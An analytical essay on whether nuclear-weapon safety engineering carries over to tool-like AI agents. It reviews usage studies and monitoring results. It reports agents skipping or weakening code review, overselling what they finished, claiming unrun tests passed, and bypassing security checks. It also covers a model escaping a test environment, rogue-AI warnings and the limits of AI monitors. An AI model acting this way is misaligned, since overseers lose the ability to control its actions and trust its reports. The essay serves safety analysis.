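# Does nuclear-style safety engineering work for today's tool-like AI deployments?

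## Nuclear surety and the claim that it carries over to AI

Nuclear surety is the discipline of keeping nuclear weapons from detonating by accident and out of the wrong hands, while making sure they can still work when a head of state orders their use. American weapon designers developed its present form from the late 1960s on, after a series of aircraft accidents. Its methods include interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless specified conditions are met), physical separation of dangerous parts, and layered safeguards designed not to fail together.

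People who build and study AI disagree about whether such methods can also contain AI systems. The dispute is mostly about agents, AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. Critics point out that an agent, unlike a fire or a short circuit, can work against its safeguards. Optimists reply that most AI in use today is closer to a bounded tool than to a determined opponent, so ordinary safety engineering works on it. Nuclear surety uses rather different methods for physical hazards and for people, so the comparison with AI depends a good deal on which methods are meant.

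### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President orders it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons. Definitions of "surety" vary. Donnell (2011), in the Sandia National Laboratories paper *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, defines it as safety, security and control of use, and adds that the Defense Department also includes reliability. The definition that includes reliability is more useful for a comparison with AI, because a weapon that could not detonate at all would satisfy "never", and so would an AI system that nobody could use.

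Reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as its designers intended. Safety concerns how it behaves once something has gone wrong, and safety engineers prefer passive features, which protect the weapon whether or not anyone intervenes. The two aims can conflict. If a firing circuit has two locks in series and each opens properly 999 times in 1,000, both will open about 998 times in 1,000. The second lock makes an accident less likely, but it also makes an ordered detonation slightly less likely. Designers settle such trade-offs separately for each warhead. For instance, insensitive high explosive is much harder to set off by shock or heat than conventional high explosive, but it takes more weight and space, and some weapons cannot accommodate it.

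Engineers also divide the conditions a weapon may meet into normal and abnormal environments. In a normal environment, such as storage, transport or planned flight, the weapon should stay in working order. In an abnormal environment, such as a plane crash, lightning, a fire or a bullet strike, it should stay safe but doesn't have to work afterward.

### One weapon in a fire

On 8 December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, struck a concrete electrical box and caught fire. Portions of the weapons burned, but there was no nuclear detonation and the contamination stayed close to the crash. Accidents like this one led engineers to test their assumptions. Donnell recounts that early designers had assumed, without a technical basis, that soldered joints would open in an accident, or that a short circuit to ground would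 turn the weapon into a dud. There had been no accidental nuclear detonations, but the tests showed that some of the reasons people had given for this were wrong. Wiring, circuit boards and safety switches behaved unpredictably in abnormal environments and could pass electricity on to the circuits that charge the weapon for firing.

If a weapon with modern safety features were in the same fire, one danger would be that burning insulation lets stray current reach the firing set, the unit that drives the detonators.

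The first defence is isolation. The firing set sits inside a barrier that blocks electrical energy from outside. The barrier must still let a genuine order through, so designers build in a switch called the strong link, which blocks that energy by default and can withstand severe heat, shock and high voltage.

Under the principle of incompatibility, the strong link responds only to a unique signal, a pattern of long and short pulses that designers choose because an accident is very unlikely to reproduce it. Current from a melted cable does not have that pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. Engineers call this failing closed, which means stopping in a safe state when something goes wrong. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) gives a sample pattern of 24 events, each of two kinds, which makes it one of about 17 million possible sequences.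 Designers adopted such signals partly because of a crash in January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. A falling bomb goes through much the same motion whether a crew releases it or a wing comes off, so the weapon needed a signal other than motion to indicate that a person meant to use it.

If the fire burns long enough, though, any barrier will melt or rupture. The principle of inoperability covers that case. The weapon contains a weak link, a part it needs to detonate, which fails at a fairly low level of heat or shock. Designers try to place it beside the strong link so that both get the same heat. By the time the strong link or the barrier gives way, the weak link has already failed, and current that gets in can no longer cause a nuclear detonation. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) describes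 the strong link as reversible and the weak link as irreversible. An authorised user has to be able to open the strong link, but nothing should restore the weak link after a fire.

The last principle is independence, which means that one safeguard's failure does not make another's more likely. A modern weapon typically has two strong links that open to different patterns. A person must enter one pattern, which the weapon never stores. The other usually comes from a subsystem that senses whether the weapon is following its expected flight path. A flaw that opens one link should therefore leave the other shut. Two identical switches would add much less protection, because the same flaw could open both.

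Sandia's name for what these parts achieve together is assured safety. Write *t*<sub>w</sub> for the moment the weak link fails and *t*<sub>i</sub> for the moment isolation is lost. The design has to ensure that

*t*<sub>w</sub> < *t*<sub>i</sub>

in any accident severe enough to break the isolation. Engineers do not have to predict how hot the fire will be or what will burn first. They need the order of the two failures, and they get it from stable physical properties such as melting temperature. Donnell argues that testing could not do the same job, because no number of destructive tests would cover every possible accident. Software has no obvious equivalent of a melting temperature, so anyone who wants to apply this part of surety to AI has to find something else that guarantees the order of failure.

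### Limits for accidents, locks for people

The best-known numbers in surety are limits on the probability of premature nuclear detonation. It must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million per credible accident or exposure in abnormal environments. The Department of Defense also requires that, if the explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Designers reach figures this small by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate subsystems, which is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

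These limits cover only part of the risk from nuclear weapons. The accident limit applies to each accident and does not restrict how many happen. Donnell counts 32 accidents in which a weapon's explosive detonated or burned or radioactive material escaped, none with even a partial nuclear detonation. If each had involved a weapon that only just met today's limit, the combined chance of a nuclear detonation would have been about 1 in 31,000. The limits also don't cover the scattering of radioactive material, which happened on a large scale when B-52s crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968. And they apply only before the weapon receives its enabling signals, so they don't cover someone sending the right signals for a bad reason.

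Surety deals with that last problem by other means, and it has done so for a long time. After a military commission called for better safety in the late 1950s, most of the modest changes that followed were aimed at deliberate unauthorised use by an adversary or an insider. The best-known device of this kind is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Missile and submarine crews need a code from outside before they can launch. Under the two-person rule, at least two cleared people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must be capable of spotting a wrong or unauthorised step. (The second person may add less than one would hope. Brewer warns that people who check a colleague's work usually do not expect to find many errors, and so make more errors themselves.)

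Surety was therefore meant to cover more than accidents, but its measures against people are different in kind. A strong link's pattern does not have to be secret to stop lightning, but a coded lock is of little use against an intruder who has the code. That is one reason why the locks come with guards, personnel screening and mock attacks that test the defences. The Department of Defense sets its well-known numerical probabilities only for accidents, which involve no opponent. For theft and sabotage it sets objectives, chiefly to deny unauthorised access and, if that fails, to regain control of the weapon immediately.

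### The objection and the reply

Critics of the transfer to AI start from that gap. A fire spreads to whatever is near it, but an agent with a task to finish can notice that a safeguard blocks one route and look for another. Safety then depends on whether the agent can find a weak spot, and it helps little to know that a random event would rarely hit one. The barriers may also be less independent, since an agent that has worked out how to get past one may be better placed to get past the next. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that a smart enough system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. In one case, which OpenAI revealed in July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and attacked a real company, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

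The optimist reply does not have to deny any of this. It is a claim about how people mostly use AI now, and it has four premises:

1. Today's deployments are mostly tool-like: they have a bounded task, a closed list of actions, capped consequences, and a person who starts the system and can stop it.
2. Models in such deployments rarely act strategically against a constraint. That is, they rarely choose an action because it gets round a safeguard they have recognised.
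3. Against other failures, such as plain errors or a model exceeding its authority without treating a safeguard as an obstacle, safeguards outside the model work as they do in other hazardous industries.
4. People can recognise in time the point at which premises 1 and 2 stop being true.

The word "rarely" in premise 2 means little without the capped consequences in premise 1. If a model acts strategically against a constraint once in 100,000 tasks, a company that runs a million tasks a day should expect about ten such actions a day. The company can tolerate that if the worst possible result is a mistaken refund, because it can fix the losses afterwards, but not if the worst result is a regional blackout. Similarly, "as in other industries" in premise 3 is reassuring only if AI companies actually install the safeguards that other industries do.

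Premise 4 is a forecast, and I think its importance is easy to underrate. Without it, the other three premises could all be true today and still lead to bad advice, because a company would keep relying on its interlocks after they had stopped working.

### Who holds these views

Few people defend all four premises together. The closest defense is probably *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, and they focus on limiting the power that capable systems acquire. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they try to give the system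 the right goals instead.

Their essay supports premise 3 most directly. They list fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop operations when a measure crosses a set threshold (stock exchanges got new ones after the 2010 "flash crash"). They also take a rule from computer security called least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task requires. They want the main defences against misuse and misalignment to be downstream of the model, such as email filters and hardened infrastructure, because a model often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

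For premise 1, they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors are costly. Their evidence includes about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance, most of which still use decades-old statistical methods. This is decent evidence about risk scoring, but much weaker evidence about agents that write code or send messages, which are the systems the critics have in mind.

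Narayanan and Kapoor do not assert premise 2. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and they call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, which developers can handle with testing, inspection of the model's internals and layered defences. This is a stronger claim than the four-premise reply makes, since it implies that safeguards can hold even when a model acts strategically. They also do not claim that the surety of nuclear weapons carries over to AI. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and when they discuss whether competition will erode safety, they choose nuclear power as the right comparison for accidents. They therefore support safety engineering in general, but do not extend that support to weapon-style safeguards.

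In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of this position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. The July attack came out of an evaluation, so it does not directly contradict a premise about deployments, but it does show that the premise omits a stage where serious failures happen. Kapoor and Narayanan report that security practitioners mostly blame such incidents on companies that skipped basic precautions, which is a strong form of premise 3. They partly agree, since known methods would have prevented the July attack, but they do not think that controlling agents is a solved problem or just a matter of applying 30-year-old security methods in a new field. They are cautiously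 optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest in it.

They support premise 4 with what they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehaving agents of 2026 came to light, and drew a fierce public reaction, while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. I find this only moderately reassuring, because it shows that clumsy failures get noticed, and we would hear about those in any case. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contains a developer's version of the same premise. The company plans to track capability increases through repeated evaluations and to act before risks fully materialise, but stating this intention doesn't show that the evaluations would catch the change in time.

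Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to July 2026, reaches a partly similar conclusion. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* collects his public remarks, most of them dated. In March 2021 he wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields, which identify, rank and analyse hazards in a form that others can follow. He called rejecting those practices wholesale one of the dumbest mistakes that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. He also counted himself among the people concerned with existential risk, which he described in 2023 as real, even if unlikely.

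OpenAI tried something similar for Codex, its code-writing model. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), OpenAI staff describe the exercise and acknowledge that the failure modes of machine-learning systems are often poorly understood, unlike those of traditional safety-critical systems. This matters for premise 3, since a weak link relies on engineers knowing how it will fail.

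Achiam opposes relying on premise 1. In April 2023 he argued that market pressure favours giving AI power and selects for systems that handle complex decisions with little or no human oversight. He called a strategy that depends on AI never getting power or resources "dead on arrival". Narayanan and Kapoor expected the opposite in 2025, that poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense. Their later admission about basic precautions brings them somewhat closer to Achiam. Achiam proposed working out, field by field, which decisions an AI system will make and what limits they need, for example on the resources it can allocate to its own computing and retraining. He wanted developers to turn many of those limits into training objectives. That would put the limits inside the model, whereas premise 3 is about safeguards outside it.

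By September 2026 he was more pessimistic. According to Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*, he warned that many rogue AI systems could appear within a few years, acting independently and trying to gain money and power, and said he would not be especially surprised if some already existed. He thought that models would not have to be much more advanced than today's to sustain themselves, and he considered it wishful thinking to rely only on complete containment or alignment. He did not think humanity was doomed, since rogue systems would have to compete for resources with better-aligned ones. But he was planning for containment failures, whereas the four-premise reply argues that we should expect few of them while deployments stay tool-like.

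## What makes an AI deployment tool-like

Premise 1 of the optimist reply gives tool-like deployments four features. To check the premise against real deployments, one has to make those features precise enough to serve as tests:

1. The task is bounded. Someone can describe in advance what a finished job looks like, and the run ends there or at a fixed limit on time or spending.
2. The list of actions is closed. The people who set the system up can write down everything it is able to do outside its own workspace, and software outside the model refuses anything else.
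3. The consequences are capped or reversible. The owner could afford or undo the worst result that the listed actions can produce, in any order.
4. A person starts the system and can stop it. The stop works whether or not the model cooperates, and the person can use it before the damage passes the cap.

A fixed list of actions can still be open-ended, because a single entry such as "use a web browser" covers nearly everything a person could do online. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 public agent tools, therefore separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general ones, such as one that controls a mouse.

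A stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem and halts the system before the loss grows too large, so it protects much better against a gradual financial loss than against a deletion that takes two seconds. A nuclear weapon's weak link also has to act in time, but it works without anyone watching.

The four tests apply to the deployment, not to the model's abilities or inclinations, so one model can pass in one setting and fail in another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) takes a similar view of autonomy, attributing it jointly to the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to judge part of autonomy without running the agent, by scoring the code that connects the model to its tools according to the impact the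 agent can have and the oversight it works under.

### Four deployments

| Deployment | Bounded task | Closed list of actions | Capped or reversible | Person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a reader checks before acting | Yes |
| Coding agent in a disposable copy of a project | Yes | Yes, at the edge of the copy | Yes, until someone adopts the code | Yes |
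| The same agent with production credentials | Yes | Rarely | No | Often too late |
| Research agent running for a week | Rarely | Rarely | Only with outside limits | In principle |

A summariser reads a file and returns text, so its design almost guarantees that it counts as tool-like. The remaining risk depends on what the reader does with the text. If a hospital turned the summaries straight into prescriptions, the consequences would no longer be capped, even though the model was the same.

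The coding agent in a disposable copy passes less obviously, because it can run any command inside the copy. But if the copy has no network connection and holds no passwords, the only thing that leaves it is a proposed change to the code. If the agent wrecks the copy, the developer throws it away. This protection ends when someone adopts the change, so that person needs to review and test it first.

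Production credentials give an agent access to the live system that customers depend on. Once an agent has them, the deployment is no longer tool-like in its actions or its consequences, even if the model and the instruction stay the same. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes an agent that carries out a delete command correctly, but on the wrong server. In a disposable copy, a reset would fix that mistake. Stein cites real incidents in which agents' mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Good backups would make the deletions reversible, but they can't undo the leak.

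A research agent that runs for a week usually has no clear end point. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that worked for 12 weeks in human-operated laboratories. People picked broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. In the final week, one laboratory created its own journal. The journal was useful because running the submitted code caught flaws that text-only review had missed, but a list of permitted actions probably wouldn't have included founding one. Such agents can still have a spending limit and no connection to anything important, which would limit the consequences even if the task is open-ended. Someone can also stop them, but may have little idea whether to do so after they have run for several days.

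### An older meaning of "tool"

The phrase "tool AI" comes from a debate about what kind of system to build. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group worried about superhuman AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In the text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool shows a person *A*, its probable results and other actions that score well. His example was Google Maps, which shows users a route without any motive to trick them into taking it. He expected general AI to work this way by default, since programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in most software.

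In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute doubted that showing someone a plan is as harmless as it sounds. A powerful planner could recommend things nobody can check, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. Requiring understandable plans also creates problems. If the program picks its explanations by how well the user's beliefs end up matching reality, it could favour a forecast that comes true only because the user believes it. He also pointed out that most software already acts without asking, as when a car applies stability control without first suggesting it to the driver.

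Anthony Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more broadly in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, for systems that do not combine high autonomy, generality and high capability. He wants guarantees that limit what such systems can do to the extent that they act on their own. By a guarantee he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, which is the standard weapon designers work to for accidents.

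The four tests avoid much of this dispute. Karnofsky's tool executes nothing, but a coding agent working in a disposable copy may execute hundreds of commands and still pass. A planner that only gives advice would fail if a grid operator had connected its advice directly to the switches. The tests also don't require a model to be free of goals or incapable of deception. A deployment can be tool-like whether or not models act against their constraints, a question covered under premise 2.

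Karnofsky was right that the two steps would be separable. A language model only produces text until someone connects it to tools. But people do connect it, and the tools increasingly let it act. Stein found that tools which change something outside the model, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools for operating a computer or browser drove the increase, which is bad news for closed lists of actions. (The figures rest on downloads, so they don't reveal how often agents actually called the tools.)

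### What the usage data show

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the most detailed evidence on premise 1. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other firms build on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each call by risk, autonomy, safeguards and human involvement. Anthropic also followed whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

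The main figures support the optimistic view. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

The longest turns are less reassuring, because the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling slightly. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

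Oversight also varies with users' experience of the product. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. A person could then still stop the system, provided that they really are watching. On the API, though, apparent human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones.

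These figures call for some caution. In manual checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But the figures may also understate oversight, because customers may review an agent's work in ways the API does not reveal, and overstate risk, because many of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests. All the traffic came from one provider, which has a commercial interest in agents looking safe. Nearly half of it was software engineering, where people can test the output fairly easily. The risk scores are also rough, with autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaging 2.2 out of 10.

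A bigger problem for premise 1 is that it concerns deployments, while Anthropic counted calls. If irreversible calls were scattered at random, a run of 100 calls would contain at least one with probability

1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.55.

Irreversible calls are surely not scattered at random, so 55% is not an estimate of anything real. But it shows that a large share of deployments could be able to do something irreversible even if only a tiny share of calls are irreversible. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits, which probably makes irreversible actions look rarer than they would in a count of deployments.

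Newer data are patchy. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the engineering-analytics company Jellyfish Research, puts the 99.9th percentile for Claude Code sessions at 94 minutes, in data that run to late April 2026. Some of that time is spent waiting. For example, one agent ran for over three hours because an automated test process had not finished. Jellyfish classes a turn as having low supervision if the person was active for at most 30% of the time. This applies to 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Turn length itself explains part of this gap, because two minutes of typing take up most of a three-minute turn but very little of a 90-minute one.

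Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides more direct evidence on whether tasks are bounded. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (such as what to do and what counts as done), but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. So in most interactive sessions, a person still sets the bounds. However, the study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which probably includes the least tool-like deployments.

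### When stopping is cheap

Most tool-like deployments are easier to protect than a nuclear weapon in one important respect, because they don't have to work on command. If a summariser stops because something looks wrong, the user can try again later or read the document. Designers can therefore let most AI tools fail closed and add safeguards that would be too obstructive for a weapon.

Suppose an AI system has to pass 20 checks before each action, and each check wrongly blocks one legitimate action in 1,000. Together they block at most about 2% of legitimate actions. That would irritate a coding team, but a missile force would have a serious problem if its own locks made one weapon in 50 fail. The "always" half of the always/never rule is much weaker for most AI tools, which makes "never" easier to approach.

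Stopping an agent isn't always safe. Anthropic's sample included agents that monitor the health of computer systems and others that respond to fire emergencies. If one of those stops silently, that may cause an accident. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had carried on. Engineers have to work out the safe state for each deployment, and some deployments don't have one.

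Failing closed also causes more disruption as runs get longer. If each action has a 2% chance of triggering a false stop, about 82% of 10-action runs will finish without one, but only about 13% of 100-action runs will. A user at the keyboard can clear a false alarm in seconds, but one who leaves the agent working overnight may return to find that it stopped after ten minutes. Anything that rewards longer and freer runs will therefore also give companies a reason to loosen the checks.

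### The pressure towards longer runs

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems confined to giving advice will lose out to systems that act. Part of the argument is Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one step can speed up a whole process. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for more of the total time, so removing the person speeds up the process more. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect and how long to compute will learn more efficiently.

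Recent evidence mostly supports the economic half of this. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments without human intervention by October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it can take most of a task from a high-level instruction to completion under human supervision, according to Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. Both companies have unusual access to the best models, but other firms will probably want to use agents this way once they can.

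Human oversight may also weaken even if no one removes the person who can stop the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automation wears down the skills and attention that oversight requires, and that approval fatigue is one symptom. A deployment could then still have a stop button, but the person in charge of it might no longer follow what the agent is doing.

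*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends placing human decisions according to risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This advice is sensible, but following it could gradually move a deployment out of the tool-like category. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be expensive and that it undermines agents' ability to operate autonomously, which is their main selling point.

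The optimists answer that companies also face regulators and courts. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe safety-related "speed limits" on highly consequential uses. Regulation often enforces these limits, as with the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how quickly road testing could expand. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but expects the pressure to remain.

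Regulators can require human oversight more easily than they can ensure its quality. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to monitor, intervene in and override high-risk systems, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that overseers can realistically do all this at each decision point. Requiring approval of every action might make oversight worse, because tired people would have more requests to click through. Limits on the consequences of an agent's actions are easier to enforce, because an inspector can check what the agent's credentials allow without judging how attentive its user is.

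Liability also mainly pushes companies to limit the consequences of a failure. A company that must compensate customers for a deleted database has good reason to keep its agents away from the live copy, or at least to pay for backups. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works through a cloud computer while its user is away, shows how both pressures can shape a product. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Duet needs approval for each payment, and that Anthropic prohibits it from trading securities or moving money between bank accounts even if the user approves. Some of the costliest actions therefore remain prohibited, even though the user no longer has to be present for the whole run.

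Premise 1 therefore looks true of most measured agent activity, but it is likely to become less true, with some parts weakening sooner than others. Customers will pay for longer runs and less supervision, so bounded tasks and attentive supervision will probably become less common first. Caps on consequences should last longer where a victim can identify the damage and the company can afford to pay for it. Liability offers much less protection when AI companies use agents for their own research. A bad experiment usually leaves no customer to compensate, and if it introduces a flaw into the next model, other people may suffer most of the harm.

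## How often models act strategically against their constraints

Even if companies keep giving agents longer runs and less supervision, their safeguards could still hold up well if the agents never worked against them. Premise 2 of the optimist reply is the slightly weaker claim that models in tool-like deployments rarely do so. Checking this claim takes care, because an ordinary mistake can do the same damage as deliberate evasion, and published counts tend to mix the two.

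### Three ways to go wrong on one task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a rounding bug in an online shop's checkout and submit the change for review. The shop requires a second person to approve every change before it goes live.

If the agent rounds up where it should round down, it has made an error. If it fixes the bug but also rewrites the discount code because that looked untidy, it has overreached, exceeding its authority without trying to get around a safeguard. If it deploys the fix without approval because it sees that the approval rule will cause a delay, it has acted strategically against a constraint.

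The shop can deal with errors and overreach by fairly ordinary means. A test that compares old and new prices would catch the rounding error, and a permission limited to the checkout files would block the rewrite. Neither has to withstand a search for weak spots. Suppose a safeguard wrongly lets through one forbidden action in 1,000. An agent that blunders into it once gets through with a probability of 0.001. If the agent makes 500 varied attempts, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

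1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.39.

A capable agent would probably do better than that, since it can learn something from each refusal.

To tell the three apart, an investigator has to check whether the model recognised the constraint, whether it persisted after a refusal, and whether it concealed what it did.

The best evidence that a model recognized a constraint is usually its chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they act. If the shop's agent wrote there that the approval rule was in its way, an innocent explanation is hard to believe. An agent that never saw the rule, or lost track of it during a long run, has overreached but hasn't acted strategically against the rule.

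Agents retry things all the time, and resending a request after a network fault is no evidence that a model is acting strategically against its constraints. Looking for another route to a result that a safeguard has just blocked is much more suggestive, while stopping to ask the developer is evidence against it.

Concealment is the hardest of the three to explain away, but strategic action does not require it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that told its user it was bypassing a security check. An agent can also conceal things when no safeguard is blocking it, for example by claiming that tests it never ran had passed.

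### Two rates from real use

The largest count comes from OpenAI, which uses an AI monitor to review its internal coding agents. The monitor covered tens of millions of runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's report on the company's March 2026 account. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of them came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI designed for rarer and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, the covert, planned pursuit of goals that people did not intend.

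If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one run in 20,000 produced a moderate alert, including alerts from deliberate tests. For the highest level, a statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no event, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With 20 million runs, that upper bound is 1.5 in 10 million. On paper, this is lower than the one-in-a-million limit that weapon designers use for each accident.

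The comparison makes the AI figure look better than it is, though, because the bound covers only what the monitor would have caught. If the monitor catches a fraction *d* of cases, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*), and *d* is probably smallest for the competent, well-hidden scheming that the top level is meant for. OpenAI has some evidence about *d*. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and it found others they had not reported. But employees mostly report what they happen to notice, so this is a fairly easy test. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, could also read the agents' reasoning, an advantage that shrinks as models do more reasoning without writing it down. The runs are also not really independent trials, because they came from a small number of models, and a new model could behave differently from the start.

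A model does not need hidden goals to get round a safeguard, because trying to finish the user's task can be enough. In the same monitoring, OpenAI found that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions, especially when a request inadvertently encouraged it, but it saw no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. These workarounds are the cases that matter for premise 2, and many of them would fall below the top alert level, so the absence of top-level alerts does not show that they are rare.

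A 2026 study took a more direct approach, using an AI judge with detailed rules to assess 8,600 coding-agent transcripts from a public collection of real sessions and the researchers' own internal traffic. A second model then argued for an innocent reading of every case the judge had rated severe, and could overturn the rating. The researchers found severe weakening of review or monitoring in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Overselling meant that an agent gave the user a false picture of what it had finished or checked. One agent recorded a dozen product decisions as the user's, although the user had never made them.

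Under the study's definition, an agent weakens review if it reduces the scrutiny of its own work without specific permission, even if it tells the user, considers the step harmless or restores the check afterwards. A case is severe if the conduct is blatant or the consequences are serious, such as unreviewed code reaching a live system. Skipping a check out of habit can therefore count as severe if the unreviewed change goes live, though that would be closer to overreach than to strategy.

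| | OpenAI's monitoring | The 8,600-transcript study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Signs of misalignment in general | Weakening of review or monitoring without permission |
| Level reported | Moderate and highest alerts | Severe, by conduct or by consequences |
| Whose sessions | Staff of one AI company | Users who appear in a public collection |
| Deliberate tests | Many of the alerts | Outside the study's aim, which was natural use |

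The rate for the public sessions is nearly 400 times OpenAI's, but most of that gap could come from different definitions. A skipped review that the study calls severe might not trigger an alert at OpenAI, and a session with a long back-and-forth may not be the same unit as one of OpenAI's runs.

The 1.9% also depends heavily on who was in the sample. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review process for an agent to weaken. A rate per demand, meaning per occasion when a safeguard has to work, would be more useful for premise 2. If only one public session in four had a review rule (an invented figure), the rate among those sessions would be 7.6%. But an agent may meet the same rule many times in a session, which would make the rate per demand lower. The rate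 per demand can't be determined from either source.

The agents' reasoning in the severe cases mostly points to overeagerness. They often called it pragmatic to skip a check, especially when the change looked small. One agent noted that its user had explicitly asked for a full review process and that it ought to respect this, then decided the fix was too minor to need it. The agent recognised the process and chose to avoid it, which only just counts as strategic action and is far from actively searching for flaws in its constraints.

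Even so, these agents weakened the review process that a company relies on to stop bad changes before they do damage.

### A model that kept trying

Much of this evidence concerns agents doing fairly short tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI wrote that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into limits in their environment, while the new model often kept trying.

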